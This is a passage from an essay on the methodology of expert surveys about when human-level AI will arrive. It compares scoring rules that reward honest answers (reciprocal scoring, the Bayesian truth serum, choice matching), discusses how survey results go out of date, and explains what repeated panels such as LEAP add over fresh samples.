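Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. Each person predicts the median forecast of another group, preferably one with a good record, and earns a better score the closer the prediction is. If an expert expects the other group to reason well from the same evidence, her best guess of its median is also her best guess of the truth. The method also requires that the groups not coordinate, since they could otherwise agree on any number and score perfectly.

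The record of AI forecasts undermines the first assumption. Suppose an expert thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 but expects superforecasters to say 40%, because they have underestimated AI before. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering 40%. This would make experts and superforecasters appear to agree more than they do, which is particularly harmful in a study of agreement.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether HLMI is more likely than not by 2050. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

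- For "yes", ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47.
- For "no", ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. This part is the same for everyone here because they all made the same prediction.

This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is "yes" will expect "yes" to be more common than other people predict, so she expects it to score well. The mathematical proof assumes many respondents who begin with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. AI experts probably do not meet this condition, since some disagree about what kind of evidence matters.

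Published surveys can also remove the incentive to answer honestly. If everyone has read that 40% of experts say yes and predicts exactly that share, both answers score ln(1), which is zero, so an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one. The method would work better for a new question than for one that ESPAI has asked since 2016.

In choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019, each person also does a second task that the researchers can score, such as predicting other people's answers. Each person's reward depends partly on how well people who gave the same answer did on that task. The method relies on people expecting those who share their true opinion to do best.

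All three methods mainly encourage honest and careful answers. None can show which expert is right about 2050, because a group can be honest, predict its own opinions perfectly and still be wrong about AI. The methods might improve a survey of agreement, but they are a poor basis for weighting experts by accuracy.

### How quickly the answers age

AI Impacts collected the answers to the 2023 ESPAI in October 2023. A preprint was available by January 2024, but the journal version did not appear until October 2025. Readers could easily have taken its "50% by 2047" as what AI researchers believed in late 2025, even though the date had moved by 13 years in the one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

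The next ESPAI took even longer to appear. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. The report is dated September 2026, 21 months after the survey and the same month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

LEAP published the results of its second survey eight weeks after the survey closed, but even results published that quickly can be out of date. In spring 2026, while panelists were answering questions about METR's time horizon, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the record from about 1.5 hours to 3.1. Panelists who answered before May 8 therefore had different information from those who answered later.

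A forecast also becomes outdated as time passes without HLMI. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, someone who had adopted the 2023 ESPAI curve (10% by 2027, 50% by 2047) and learned nothing else should lower their probability of HLMI by 2047 to 40/90, or 44%, because the 10% chance of arrival by 2027 has been ruled out. In practice, they will also have learned how fast AI progressed in the meantime, which could move their forecast much further in either direction.

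To prevent misreadings, researchers should put the date of the answers next to every result and convert answers such as "in 20 years" into calendar years. A journal publishing two-year-old forecasts could also ask a small sample of the original respondents whether they have changed their minds.

### What a repeated panel adds

ESPAI draws a new group of respondents each time, so a change in its results could reflect changed opinions or a different mix of people. Suppose half of a survey's respondents are academics who expect HLMI in 2060, and the other half work in industry and expect it in 2040. Their average forecast is 2050. If 70% of the next survey's respondents work in industry, the average becomes 2046, even though nobody has changed their mind.

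A panel avoids this when researchers compare only the people who answered both times. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level among people who completed both surveys:

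| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 levels because superforecasters moved further. The averages cover the same people both times, so new members joining cannot explain the change.

The panel's averages moved by less than half a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown the small overall increase but not these individual changes.

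Panels have their own biases. People who find the surveys tedious or are embarrassed by their earlier forecasts may drop out, and a comparison of those who remain would miss them. Panelists may also become less typical of their profession as they practice forecasting and follow AI news more closely. A panel is therefore better for measuring how opinions change than what the whole field thinks, and it works best alongside occasional surveys of new people.

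The question about AI's effect on society also shows that a repeated question may not be a useful seed question. LEAP's researchers consider the answer inherently subjective and do not plan to resolve it. They can measure how much their panelists' answers have changed since 2025, but not whether the answers have become more accurate.
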